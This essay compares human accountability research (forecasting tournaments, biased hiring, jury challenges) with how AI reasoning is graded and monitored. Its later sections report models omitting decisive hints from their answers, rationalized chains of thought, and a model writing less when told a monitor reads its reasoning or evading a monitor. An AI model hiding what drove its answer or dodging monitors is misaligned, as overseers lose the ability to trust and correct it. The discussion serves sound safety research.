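A 2007 directive, for example, told American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources, express uncertainty, consider alternatives where appropriate and argue logically. An analyst who follows these rules from the start will probably think better. But an analyst who has already made up her mind can add a paragraph on alternatives to a finished report, and a reviewer who sees only the report may not be able to tell the difference. Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that process accountability can become this kind of façade, meant to deflect awkward questions. The directive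 also asked for accurate judgments, but conceded that accuracy can be hard to establish.

How an experimenter asks for reasons may also matter. Patil and colleagues note that changing one or two words can turn a polite request into a demand. In most experiments on process accountability, participants expected an interview about their methods. Participants accountable for outcomes often had no interview and received only a bonus for good results. Those who expected an interview may have felt that the researchers valued their opinions, which could explain some of the apparent benefit of process accountability.

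### Accuracy when people must justify their methods

In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared people who had to justify their methods (process accountability) with people judged on their results. The first group gave better-calibrated probabilities, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. But the same study found that process accountability also made people use irrelevant information more often, according to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017). Both effects could come from trying to take everything into account.

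The benefit of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), by Bart de Langhe and two colleagues, reports three studies in which people estimated a quantity from several features. In the simpler tasks, each feature added a fixed amount to the answer, as if every extra bedroom raised a house's price by the same sum. People did better at these tasks when they were accountable for their process, but the advantage disappeared in the more complex tasks.

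De Langhe and his colleagues think process accountability helps people apply rules, such as adding up the value of each feature, but does not help them judge a new case by its resemblance to cases they remember. Reviewers describe their result for complex tasks differently. Patil and colleagues say outcome accountability improved performance, while Hoffmann and colleagues say process and outcome accountability led to equal accuracy.

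Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit even in a simple task. In their first experiment, 144 people in Berlin learned to estimate how toxic imaginary bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The effect of each feature depended on the others. One group had to justify 20 of their 250 practice estimates, without knowing in advance which ones. They had to explain each of these 20 clearly enough for another person to reproduce it, and their chance of winning a €50 voucher rose with how well that person did. A second group stated how much each feature had contributed, and a third gave no explanation.

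In a later test on new bugs, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 50 was 6.2 for the group that had justified its estimates, 5.7 for the second group and 5.5 for the third. The data were about five and a half times more probable if explaining made no difference than if it did. A second experiment used a task in which the features added up, the kind in which de Langhe and his colleagues had found a benefit. The typical error was 6.2 with justification and 5.8 without. Having to justify an estimate did make people less confident in it.

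Hoffmann and colleagues paid all participants for accuracy and told them the right answer after each practice estimate. Even those who gave no explanations had good reason to think carefully, which left less room for justification to help. The audience was also unusual, because it wanted instructions it could follow and did not ask whether the method was good.

### Ten months of forecasting

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), produced a result that goes against most of the laboratory research. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability. For ten months, participants gave probabilities for events such as a North Korean missile test. They could update their forecasts and write explanations. All had 90 minutes of training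 in forecasting, including how to find out how often similar events had happened before.

The organizers judged one group only on accuracy and another only on its process. They gave accuracy and process equal weight for a third group. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a question with two possible answers is

*Brier score* = (*p*₁ − *o*₁)² + (*p*₂ − *o*₂)²

Here *p* is the probability a forecaster gives to each answer, and *o* is 1 for the answer that turns out to be right and 0 for the other. A forecaster who gives 75 per cent to the right answer scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.5.

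Other forecasters, who were not competing with the participants, read the participants' explanations and could change their own forecasts in response. The table shows the Brier score of each group's average forecast and how often one of the group's explanations led a reader to change a forecast.

| What the organizers judged | Brier score | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | 0.330 | 10.6% |
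| Process and accuracy | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Accuracy only | 0.277 | 8.2% |

The people judged only on process wrote the most persuasive explanations but had the least accurate average forecast. Their explanations still helped readers. Across all the groups, 85 per cent of the changes readers made to their own forecasts were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the explanation. Process accountability therefore led to more helpful changes.

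The process score measured forecasters' thinking only indirectly. Half of it came from trained readers' ratings of how useful each explanation was and how well it applied the training. The other half came from how often forecasters updated their forecasts, how many links they put in their explanations, how many news links they clicked, and how many longer comments they wrote. These habits had correlated with accuracy in earlier tournaments, but rewarding them can weaken that correlation, since a forecaster can click on an article without reading it. Participants did not know exactly what Chang and colleagues were counting, which would have made it harder to inflate their scores deliberately.

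The experiment does not show that judging people on results is always better. For individual forecasters, the difference between the process and accuracy groups was small, about 0.018 on the Brier score, and there was no reliable difference on a second measure of accuracy. The gap was larger on questions later in the tournament. People who are judged on accuracy need time and frequent feedback to learn what works. This tournament provided both, whereas participants in most earlier experiments attended a single session.

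The rules may also not have been much use that year. Among people judged on accuracy, those without training scored 0.269, slightly better than the 0.277 of those with it (lower is better). The training had improved forecasts in earlier years. In every group, forecasters who reported following it were more accurate, but more diligent people may simply have been more likely to follow it. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one version of each system.

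The paper also reports that people who were not accountable did much worse, with a score of 0.411 compared with 0.282 for people judged on accuracy in the same part of the study. But the first group received no feedback or training, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the organizers assigned people to it at random, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between judging people on process and judging them on accuracy.

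### Good reasons for biased choices

Employers can't check a rejection the way they can check a forecast, because they never find out how the rejected candidate would have done. Researchers can still run a cue test by changing a candidate's sex or race and leaving everything else the same.

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions. In one, participants chose a manager for a construction company. One of the two leading candidates had more education and the other had more experience. The researchers varied which candidate was a woman, and gave some participants only the candidates' initials.

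| Candidate with more education | Participants who chose that candidate | Participants who ranked education above experience |
|---|---|---|
| Sex not stated | 76% | 48% |
| Man | 75% | 50% |
| Woman | 43% | 22% |

Someone who chose the experienced man could say that experience matters most on a building site, and few managers would object. Only a comparison of the groups shows the problem, which is that participants valued education more when the man had more of it.

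Norton and colleagues conclude that people inflate the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate has, and so appear unbiased to themselves and others. A participant might do this by first preferring the man and then looking for a reason, which would be post-hoc rationalization. Or the candidates' sexes might first change how important experience seems to him, and he might then choose on that basis. In the second case his reason would be true but incomplete, like Sylvia's belief that the right-hand stockings were brighter. An employer who did either would be discriminating, and her explanation would look the same.

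American courts have a formal procedure for judging reasons of this kind. Lawyers choosing a jury can exclude a certain number of people by peremptory challenge, normally without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not exclude jurors because of their race, and later decisions extended the ban to other lawyers and to exclusion by sex. If a lawyer appears to have broken the rule, the judge asks for a neutral reason and then decides whether the exclusion was intentional discrimination. The reason doesn't have to be good, though a weak one may make the judge suspicious.

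*Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (Sommers and Norton, 2007) tested what this procedure could detect. College students, law students and lawyers played a prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant and could exclude one of two possible jurors. The first was familiar with police misconduct, and the second was sceptical about statistics, so a prosecutor might reasonably worry about either. One juror was Black and the other white, and the researchers varied which. Participants excluded the first juror 77 per cent of the time when he was Black and 53 per cent when he was white.

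They rarely mentioned race. According to *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, a law article that discusses the study, 96 per cent gave either the first juror's knowledge of police misconduct or the second juror's scepticism about statistics as their most important reason. Even if the other 4 per cent had all been in the group that saw the first juror as Black, they would have made up only about 8 per cent of that group. Race changed the decisions of at least 24 per cent of the group, so at least 16 per cent must have been swayed by race and given something else as their main reason.

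The experiment can't show whether these people were lying or confabulating. Someone who knows that race influenced her has a motive to hide it, while someone who doesn't know may sincerely believe that the juror's views about the police were her reason. The *Batson* procedure works badly in both cases, because a judge has little chance of spotting a skilful liar, and a sincere lawyer has no intention to discriminate for the judge to find. Bennett (2010) counts the procedure among the parts of jury selection that allow implicit bias to persist.

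Judges' written reasons can also leave out what influenced their decisions. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal. They varied both a relevant earlier ruling and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The defendant's characteristics affected the decisions, but the earlier ruling had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed legal considerations but not the defendant's characteristics.

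This is close to a cue test on professionals whose job includes writing reasons. With only 32 judges, Spamann and Klöhn could easily have missed a modest effect of the earlier ruling, so the judges may have been right to discuss it. It is harder to defend their leaving out the defendant's characteristics. But a judge who knew that those characteristics had swayed her could hardly say so in an opinion, because that would be grounds for overturning it. Requiring legal reasons may therefore make the written account less faithful, even if writing it sometimes helps a judge notice a weak argument.

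### Choosing the criteria first

If people adjust their criteria to fit the candidate they prefer, one remedy is to make them choose the criteria before they know who the candidates are. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested this in 2005. They asked people to evaluate a man or a woman, either streetwise or well educated, for the job of police chief. Participants rated men and women with matching files as equally streetwise or educated, but they considered an applicant's strengths more important for the job when the applicant was a man. For a professor of women's studies, they favoured women instead.

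In another experiment, participants who committed themselves to criteria before learning the applicant's sex showed no discrimination. This is better evidence than a change in their explanations would have been, because the researchers measured whom they wanted to hire. It also suggests that the shifting criteria helped to cause the discrimination and were not just an excuse for it. But people may still have chosen by sex and made up their reasons afterwards. Fixing the criteria would then have reduced discrimination by making an acceptable excuse harder to find, since someone who can't find one may give up the choice she wanted to make.

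Committing early had the opposite effect in the study of political opinions, where it made accountable people more defensive. This is because a person who has marked her position on capital punishment has a conclusion to defend, whereas a manager who has decided that education matters most has chosen a standard without yet knowing which candidate it will favour.

The remedy needs more testing. Uhlmann later worked on Tierney, Hardy and colleagues' *Creative destruction in science*, a replication project that included research on sex discrimination in hiring. *REVERSAL*, an online post about a different, very influential study of hiring in science, reports that the original found bias against women, while three much larger replications found bias against men. To test again whether fixed criteria reduce discrimination, researchers will first need a situation in which people discriminate without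 them.

Choosing criteria in advance limits one way of reaching a biased decision, but the criteria themselves can still be unfair. An employer who knows that most male applicants have military experience and most female applicants don't can favour men by requiring it. The employer also has to stick to the criteria even when an applicant has an unexpected strength that would help in the job.

### Excluding jurors without having to prove intent

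Washington State has tried another remedy. Under General Rule 37, which its Supreme Court adopted in 2018, a judge must refuse a peremptory challenge if an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor in it. The judge does not have to find that the lawyer meant to discriminate. The rule defines the observer as someone who knows that unconscious bias, as well as deliberate discrimination, has unfairly kept people off juries.

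The rule also lists reasons that judges should presume invalid because lawyers have often used them to exclude jurors from minorities. They include distrust of the police, previous contact with officers and living in a high-crime neighbourhood. A lawyer may give one of these reasons sincerely, and it may even be relevant to the case, but her sincerity isn't enough to make it valid.

In Sommers and Norton's experiment, a prosecutor who excluded a Black juror for his familiarity with police misconduct would probably have had trouble under this rule. Excluding a Black juror for his doubts about statistics might have caused less trouble, since that reason isn't on the list, but the judge would still have to decide how the exclusion could look to an informed observer.

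The argument for the rule is that judges have some chance of applying it correctly. They can't observe a lawyer's motive, but they can compare the jurors she excluded with those she kept, and check whether she asked both groups the same questions. The drawback is that judges will sometimes refuse a challenge that had nothing to do with race. In the experiment, 53 per cent of participants excluded the first juror even when he was white, so many of those who excluded him when he was Black would have done so anyway, but no one could tell which ones from the reasons they gave.

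Experiments like Sommers and Norton's show why the old test fails, but they don't measure how well the new one works. To measure that, researchers would have to compare who serves on juries before and after the rule, and account for other changes over the same period. Counting the challenges judges refuse would not be enough, because lawyers may make fewer challenges or find reasons that aren't on the list. Arizona went further and abolished peremptory challenges starting in 2022. Lawyers there can still ask a judge to remove a juror who can't be fair, but they can no longer exclude jurors for reasons of their own choosing.

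## What models do when their reasoning is judged

A lawyer who has to explain why she excluded a juror can look for a reason the judge will accept. Training can have a similar effect on a model's reasoning without the model looking for an acceptable reason. If a grader scores some kinds of reasoning higher than others, training makes the model more likely to write the high-scoring kind, even if it has little to do with how the model gets its answers.

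### How a step grader works

A process reward model grades another model's reasoning one step at a time. Given the question and the solution so far, it estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. To build one, developers collect solutions, have people or other models mark each step as right or wrong, and train the grader to predict the marks.

A common way to score a whole solution is to multiply the step scores:

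*solution score* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Five steps at 0.95 give a solution score of 0.77. If the grader gives one of them 0.2 instead, the score drops to 0.16.

Developers can use these scores without changing the model, by having it write many solutions and keeping the one that scores highest. They can also use them in reinforcement learning, where the model writes several solutions, the grader scores each step, and training makes steps that scored above average more likely and the others less likely. If the grader scores only the final answer, every step in a solution gets the same reward, so training discourages the good steps in a failed solution along with the mistake that made it fail.

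The way developers combine the scores affects what the model learns. If the reward is the sum of the step scores, a model can increase it by padding its solution with true but pointless steps. Multiplying the scores removes that incentive, but then every extra step slightly lowers the reward, even a useful check.

Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022). On grade-school problems, both led to about the same number of wrong answers, but getting correct reasoning behind the right answers required either feedback on steps or a learned grader that imitated it. Their best system reduced the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0 per cent, the best earlier result, to 3.4 per cent.

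In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI moved on to competition problems and trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human labels for individual steps. When it was used to choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem, its choice was right 78.2 per cent of the time, compared with 72.4 per cent for a grader trained on final answers and 69.6 per cent for picking the most common answer. The researchers used the grader only to choose solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

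Step grading does not seem to have become the standard way to train reasoning models. DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It says that general reasoning is hard to divide into steps, that intermediate steps are hard to judge, and that a model in training learns to exploit a learned grader's mistakes. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek relied mainly on rules that checked R1's final answers. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still lists process supervision among the methods developers use to train reasoning models. But leading developers publish little about their rewards, so outsiders can't tell how much they grade steps.

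### Valid steps that did not find the answer

Suppose a model has to say whether 391 is prime, and a note in the prompt says that a professor once mentioned 17 as a factor. The model writes:

1. If 17 divides 391, then 391 is not prime.
2. 17 × 20 = 340, which leaves 51.
3. 51 = 17 × 3.
4. So 391 = 17 × 23, and it is not prime.

Every step is valid, and a good grader might give each one 0.98, for a solution score of 0.92. But the steps don't mention the note, which changed the answer. Without it, this model tries 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13, finds that none divides 391, stops too early and answers that 391 is prime.

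The grader did its job, which was to check whether the steps are correct. It would give the same score to a model that had worked through the primes and found 17 by itself, but only that model is likely to get the next number right.

A strict grader limits the damage a bad hint can do. If the professor had named 13, no valid calculation would have confirmed it, because 13 × 30 is 390. But questions of judgement often have sound arguments for more than one answer. When people chose a manager for a construction company, they could cite one candidate's education or the other's experience, and a step grader would have had little reason to object to either.

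An invalid step can also have no effect on the answer. Barez and colleagues describe how a model may wrongly calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then use the correct length, 13, to find the perimeter without mentioning the error. A step grader would be right to mark down the 16, even though the answer didn't depend on it.

Other steps may be correct but make no difference to the answer. Li and colleagues looked for such steps in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning questions. After each step, they estimated from the model's activations whether it had settled on the right answer, and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps. Of the mismatches they classified, 58.0 per cent involved steps during which the estimate hardly changed. They call these steps confabulated.

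They also report that the model's answer never changed during these steps, but this is nearly true by definition because they had selected steps where the estimate was stable. They found better evidence by replacing the text of such steps with other text, which lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A process reward model would still reward the original steps if they were correct.

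Researchers often treat written steps as an account of how a model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 21.7 per cent of them, the main method or a safety argument relied on this assumption, for instance by reading a model's reasoning to find out why it made errors. The same was true of 14 out of 35 medical papers. A process reward model could make a medical system's written steps more accurate without making them better at showing how the system reached a diagnosis.

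### Training on the wrong reasoning

If reasoning text helps a model because of its meaning, training a model on irrelevant text should make its answers worse. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University tested this by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search for the path, and the path itself. The records came from A-star, a standard search algorithm, so a program could check whether each step was valid.

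Models trained on correct records of maze searches sometimes wrote invalid records and still found the right path. The researchers then paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched records did about as well overall, and better on some kinds of maze that were not in the training data. Kambhampati and his colleagues conclude that intermediate text can help a model even if it doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

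That conclusion is hard to extend to models trained on relevant reasoning. Training a model only on mismatched records does not teach it to rely on their content, and it may have learned to use the extra text as room for computation. That would not show that other models ignore the content of their reasoning. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested on the television problem, for example, clearly used the altered percentage in its working. The maze models also learned a narrow task in a formal notation, which has little in common with an argument in English.

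These objections don't explain why models trained on correct records found correct paths after invalid searches. The models had every opportunity to learn to rely on the search, but their success evidently didn't always depend on the search being valid. A grader that checked their steps would have marked down correct solutions.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried something similar with ordinary reasoning in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on long worked solutions. Training it on solutions with wrong final answers lowered its accuracy by only 3.2 per cent, while shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. They concluded that the structure of a solution matters more than the content of its steps. But a single mistake can make the final answer of a long solution wrong, so the model may still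 have learned from many correct steps. The order of the steps is also part of an argument's content, because a conclusion has to follow from what came before it.

### Hints that the answer leaves out

Many reasoning models write out their thinking and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 runs where one of 12 open models gave the wrong answer that a hint suggested. The runs came from the same experiment as *Lie to Me*. For each kind of hint, Young searched both texts for a few keywords, such as "professor" or "leaked".

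| | Keyword in the answer | No keyword in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword in the thinking | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| No keyword in the thinking | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

When the thinking contained a keyword, the answer left it out 63 per cent of the time, so someone who read only the answers would miss most of the references to hints. In about one case in eight, neither the thinking nor the answer contained a keyword.

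However, a model can use a keyword without acknowledging the hint. The lists include "source", "pattern", "consistent" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in reasoning about a science question without referring to the hint. The thinking often runs to thousands of tokens, so it has many more chances to include one of these words.

Young argues that the 48 cases in the bottom left of the table, where only the answer contains a keyword, confirm that models systematically leave hints out of their answers. If mentions in the two texts were independent, there would be about 422 such cases, or 374 more. But there are also 374 fewer cases with a keyword only in the thinking than independence would predict. The comparison therefore shows that keywords tend to appear in both texts or in neither. The table is imbalanced simply because the thinking contains keywords more often than the answers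 do.

Models differed widely in how often they mentioned the hint in their thinking but not in their answers. Qwen3.5-27B did so in 19.6 per cent of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 93.0 per cent. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained a keyword. Differences in answer length could explain part of the gap between the two models.

How often models mentioned a hint only in their thinking also depended on the kind of hint. This happened in 72.2 per cent of cases when the hint was a claim about the model's earlier answer, 62.7 per cent when it was a stolen answer key and 38.7 per cent when it was a professor's opinion. Young calls the first two patterns covert compliance. Models might leave the stolen key out of their answers because using it is improper, but that wouldn't explain the first pattern, since there is nothing improper about agreeing with an earlier answer. Models may mention the professor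 in their answers more often because an expert's support makes an answer more convincing.

Young suggests that models learn these omissions from training that rewards only correct answers, but training on people's preferences is a more likely cause. People may prefer short, confident-sounding answers, whereas leaving out the hint doesn't increase a reward that depends only on which option the model picks.

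The two texts differ much as a person's private thoughts differ from her public account. A judge may know that a defendant's character bothers her and leave it out of her opinion. Someone who gave a high mark to the opinion alone would be rewarding the public account. The model's omission differs from what usually happened in the card trick, where people had often lost track of the choice they were explaining. The model still has the hint and its own remarks about the hint in its input when it writes its answer.

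Developers can read a model's thinking text, so it is not private in the way that thoughts are. It resembles the notes of Tetlock's participants, which were supposedly confidential but still leaned towards the views of the audience they expected. Developers can also train on the thinking text, which may change what the model writes there.

### Why OpenAI keeps reasoning from its graders

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves that intention out. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from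 several AI companies and other organizations, warns that this advantage may be fragile and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

Penalizing what a reasoning trace says can teach a model to stop mentioning a behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. The guidelines still call for graders to penalize attempts to exploit the training environment. The aim is to reward or punish the model's actions and leave its reasoning for a separate monitor to use as evidence.

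It is hard to keep a model's reasoning hidden from the graders used in training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had accidentally seen the reasoning during some of the training for its recent models. Anthropic had made the same mistake. OpenAI argued that the accident had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

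Even perfect separation might not fully protect the reasoning. The same model writes the thinking and the answer, so training it to avoid a subject in its answers might also make it avoid the subject while thinking. Factors other than graders also affect monitorability, as OpenAI's latest model suggests.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI described the decrease in the model card as "substantial" and said it appeared at most output lengths.

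OpenAI also measured whether models could change their reasoning when told to. A model that can do this well might be able to keep something out of its reasoning. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had described such control as low across leading models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these results for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

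| Model | Cases where it changed its reasoning as instructed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These figures measure what the models can do when asked, so they don't show how often Astra alters its reasoning on its own. Other tests came closer to measuring that. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some successful simulated attacks contained commands to the model's tools but no reasoning text, so a monitor could have judged them only by the model's actions.

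Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several other safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it triggered about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the system that raised the warnings relied partly on the model's reasoning, a less monitorable model would also have triggered fewer of them, even if it behaved no better.

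OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examines influences on monitorability other than grading. It studies how well models reason without writing anything and how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Models that predicted ordinary text more accurately, and models with certain changes in architecture, reasoned better without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

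If models need written steps for fewer tasks, METR's reassuring result will apply to fewer tasks. Hiding the reasoning from graders avoids adding another cause of less informative text, but it can't prevent this one.

### The case for grading steps anyway

Judging only final answers rewards a lucky guess as much as a careful solution, a fault that defenders of process accountability also see in judging employees by results. A model that guesses on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. A grader that checks each step can withhold credit from a guess that comes with bad reasoning. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, the grader can also penalize that step without penalizing the first six.

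Sometimes the user wants the steps themselves. A student who asks for help with a proof usually knows the conclusion from the question and needs each line to follow from the one before. In late 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a proof-writing model trained with a verifier that graded its proofs for rigour. A second check tested whether the faults the verifier reported were real. For this purpose it hardly matters whether the model guessed the key idea first, because a reader can check the proof without knowing where it came from.

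Developers can also grade the worked solution in a model's answer without showing the grader the model's thinking. This is compatible with OpenAI's guideline and still discourages faulty arguments. But as Young's comparison shows, the answer may leave out the hint that decided it. A high score would mean that the argument is sound, but would give little evidence of what else had influenced the model.

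Lightman and colleagues used a grader to choose among finished solutions, which avoids training the model to get high scores from it. But the grader can still choose a bad solution by mistake. If one bad solution in a thousand wrongly gets a high score, a search through 1,860 solutions has a good chance of finding one.

Grading a model's reasoning is worth doing when the steps can be checked. Uesato's results suggest that it greatly reduces the number of right answers with bad reasoning. Users are better off with a sound argument, even if the model found it with help, as long as they don't treat it as a record of how the model reached its answer.

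### Testing what caused the answer

The simplest causal check is the cue test, which here means running the question about 391 several times with the professor's note and several times without it. If the answer consistently changes, the note made the difference, even if the steps look good. Barez and colleagues recommend this kind of test, or reordering the options, to find biased answers that the reasoning rationalizes.

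These reruns work only if someone suspects the right cue and removes it, whereas a grader can score any solution it receives. Some causes aren't in the prompt, such as the internal shortcut Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues say that in such cases the text may look perfectly coherent, and that only examining the model's internals will reveal the problem.

Another check is to edit a step, for example by changing "leaves 51" to "leaves 52", and see whether the model now finds a remainder of 1 and decides that 17 doesn't divide 391. If it does, the model was using that line of its working, though editing can itself change how a model treats a step. The answer could also depend on the note, which may have supplied the 17 that the steps then confirmed. Both checks are therefore needed to tell whether the model used its working to find the answer, used it to check the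 answer, or wrote working that didn't affect the answer.

Developers can also train a model to resist cues. In 2024 James Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to give the same reasoning with and without a biasing cue. Training with one kind of cue reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86 per cent on new tasks, and from other kinds of cue by an average of 37 per cent, so developers still need to test for unfamiliar cues. Where the training works, the cue no longer affects the answer, and the reasoning doesn't need to mention it. The method suits only influences that a model should ignore. If the professor's tip about 17 is correct, a model that ignores it will do worse.

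Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, aim for a different kind of consistency, between the reasoning and the output. They reward a chain of thought for how much it tells a reader about what the model goes on to do. The measure is mutual information, which in its basic form is

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after an observer reads the chain of thought. Suppose a model refuses half the requests it receives. Before reading its reasoning, the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will refuse. If the reasoning lets her predict the outcome correctly 90 per cent of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has provided about 0.53 bits of information.

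Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses. Because the reward needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad reasoning, it doesn't punish a model for what it admits in its reasoning.

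But a rationalization can be very informative about the output. A one-sided argument for the professor's answer lets a reader predict that answer almost perfectly, even if the argument never mentions the professor. The reward would make the reasoning agree with the answer, which is useful to a monitor, but the reasoning still might not reveal what caused either of them.

Counterfactual simulation training comes closer to testing causes. It rewards reasoning that helps another model predict how the first would answer if the question changed. Li and colleagues cite evidence that it can improve faithfulness in controlled settings. In the example with 391, the four valid steps would suggest that the model can find the factor by itself, so a reader would wrongly predict that it would say "not prime" even without the note. If the model had written that it tried 17 because of the professor, the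 reader would have had reason to doubt that prediction. This method also rewards the reasoning text directly, so a model might learn to write whatever helps the predictor on the changes used in training. Developers would have to test it on other changes.
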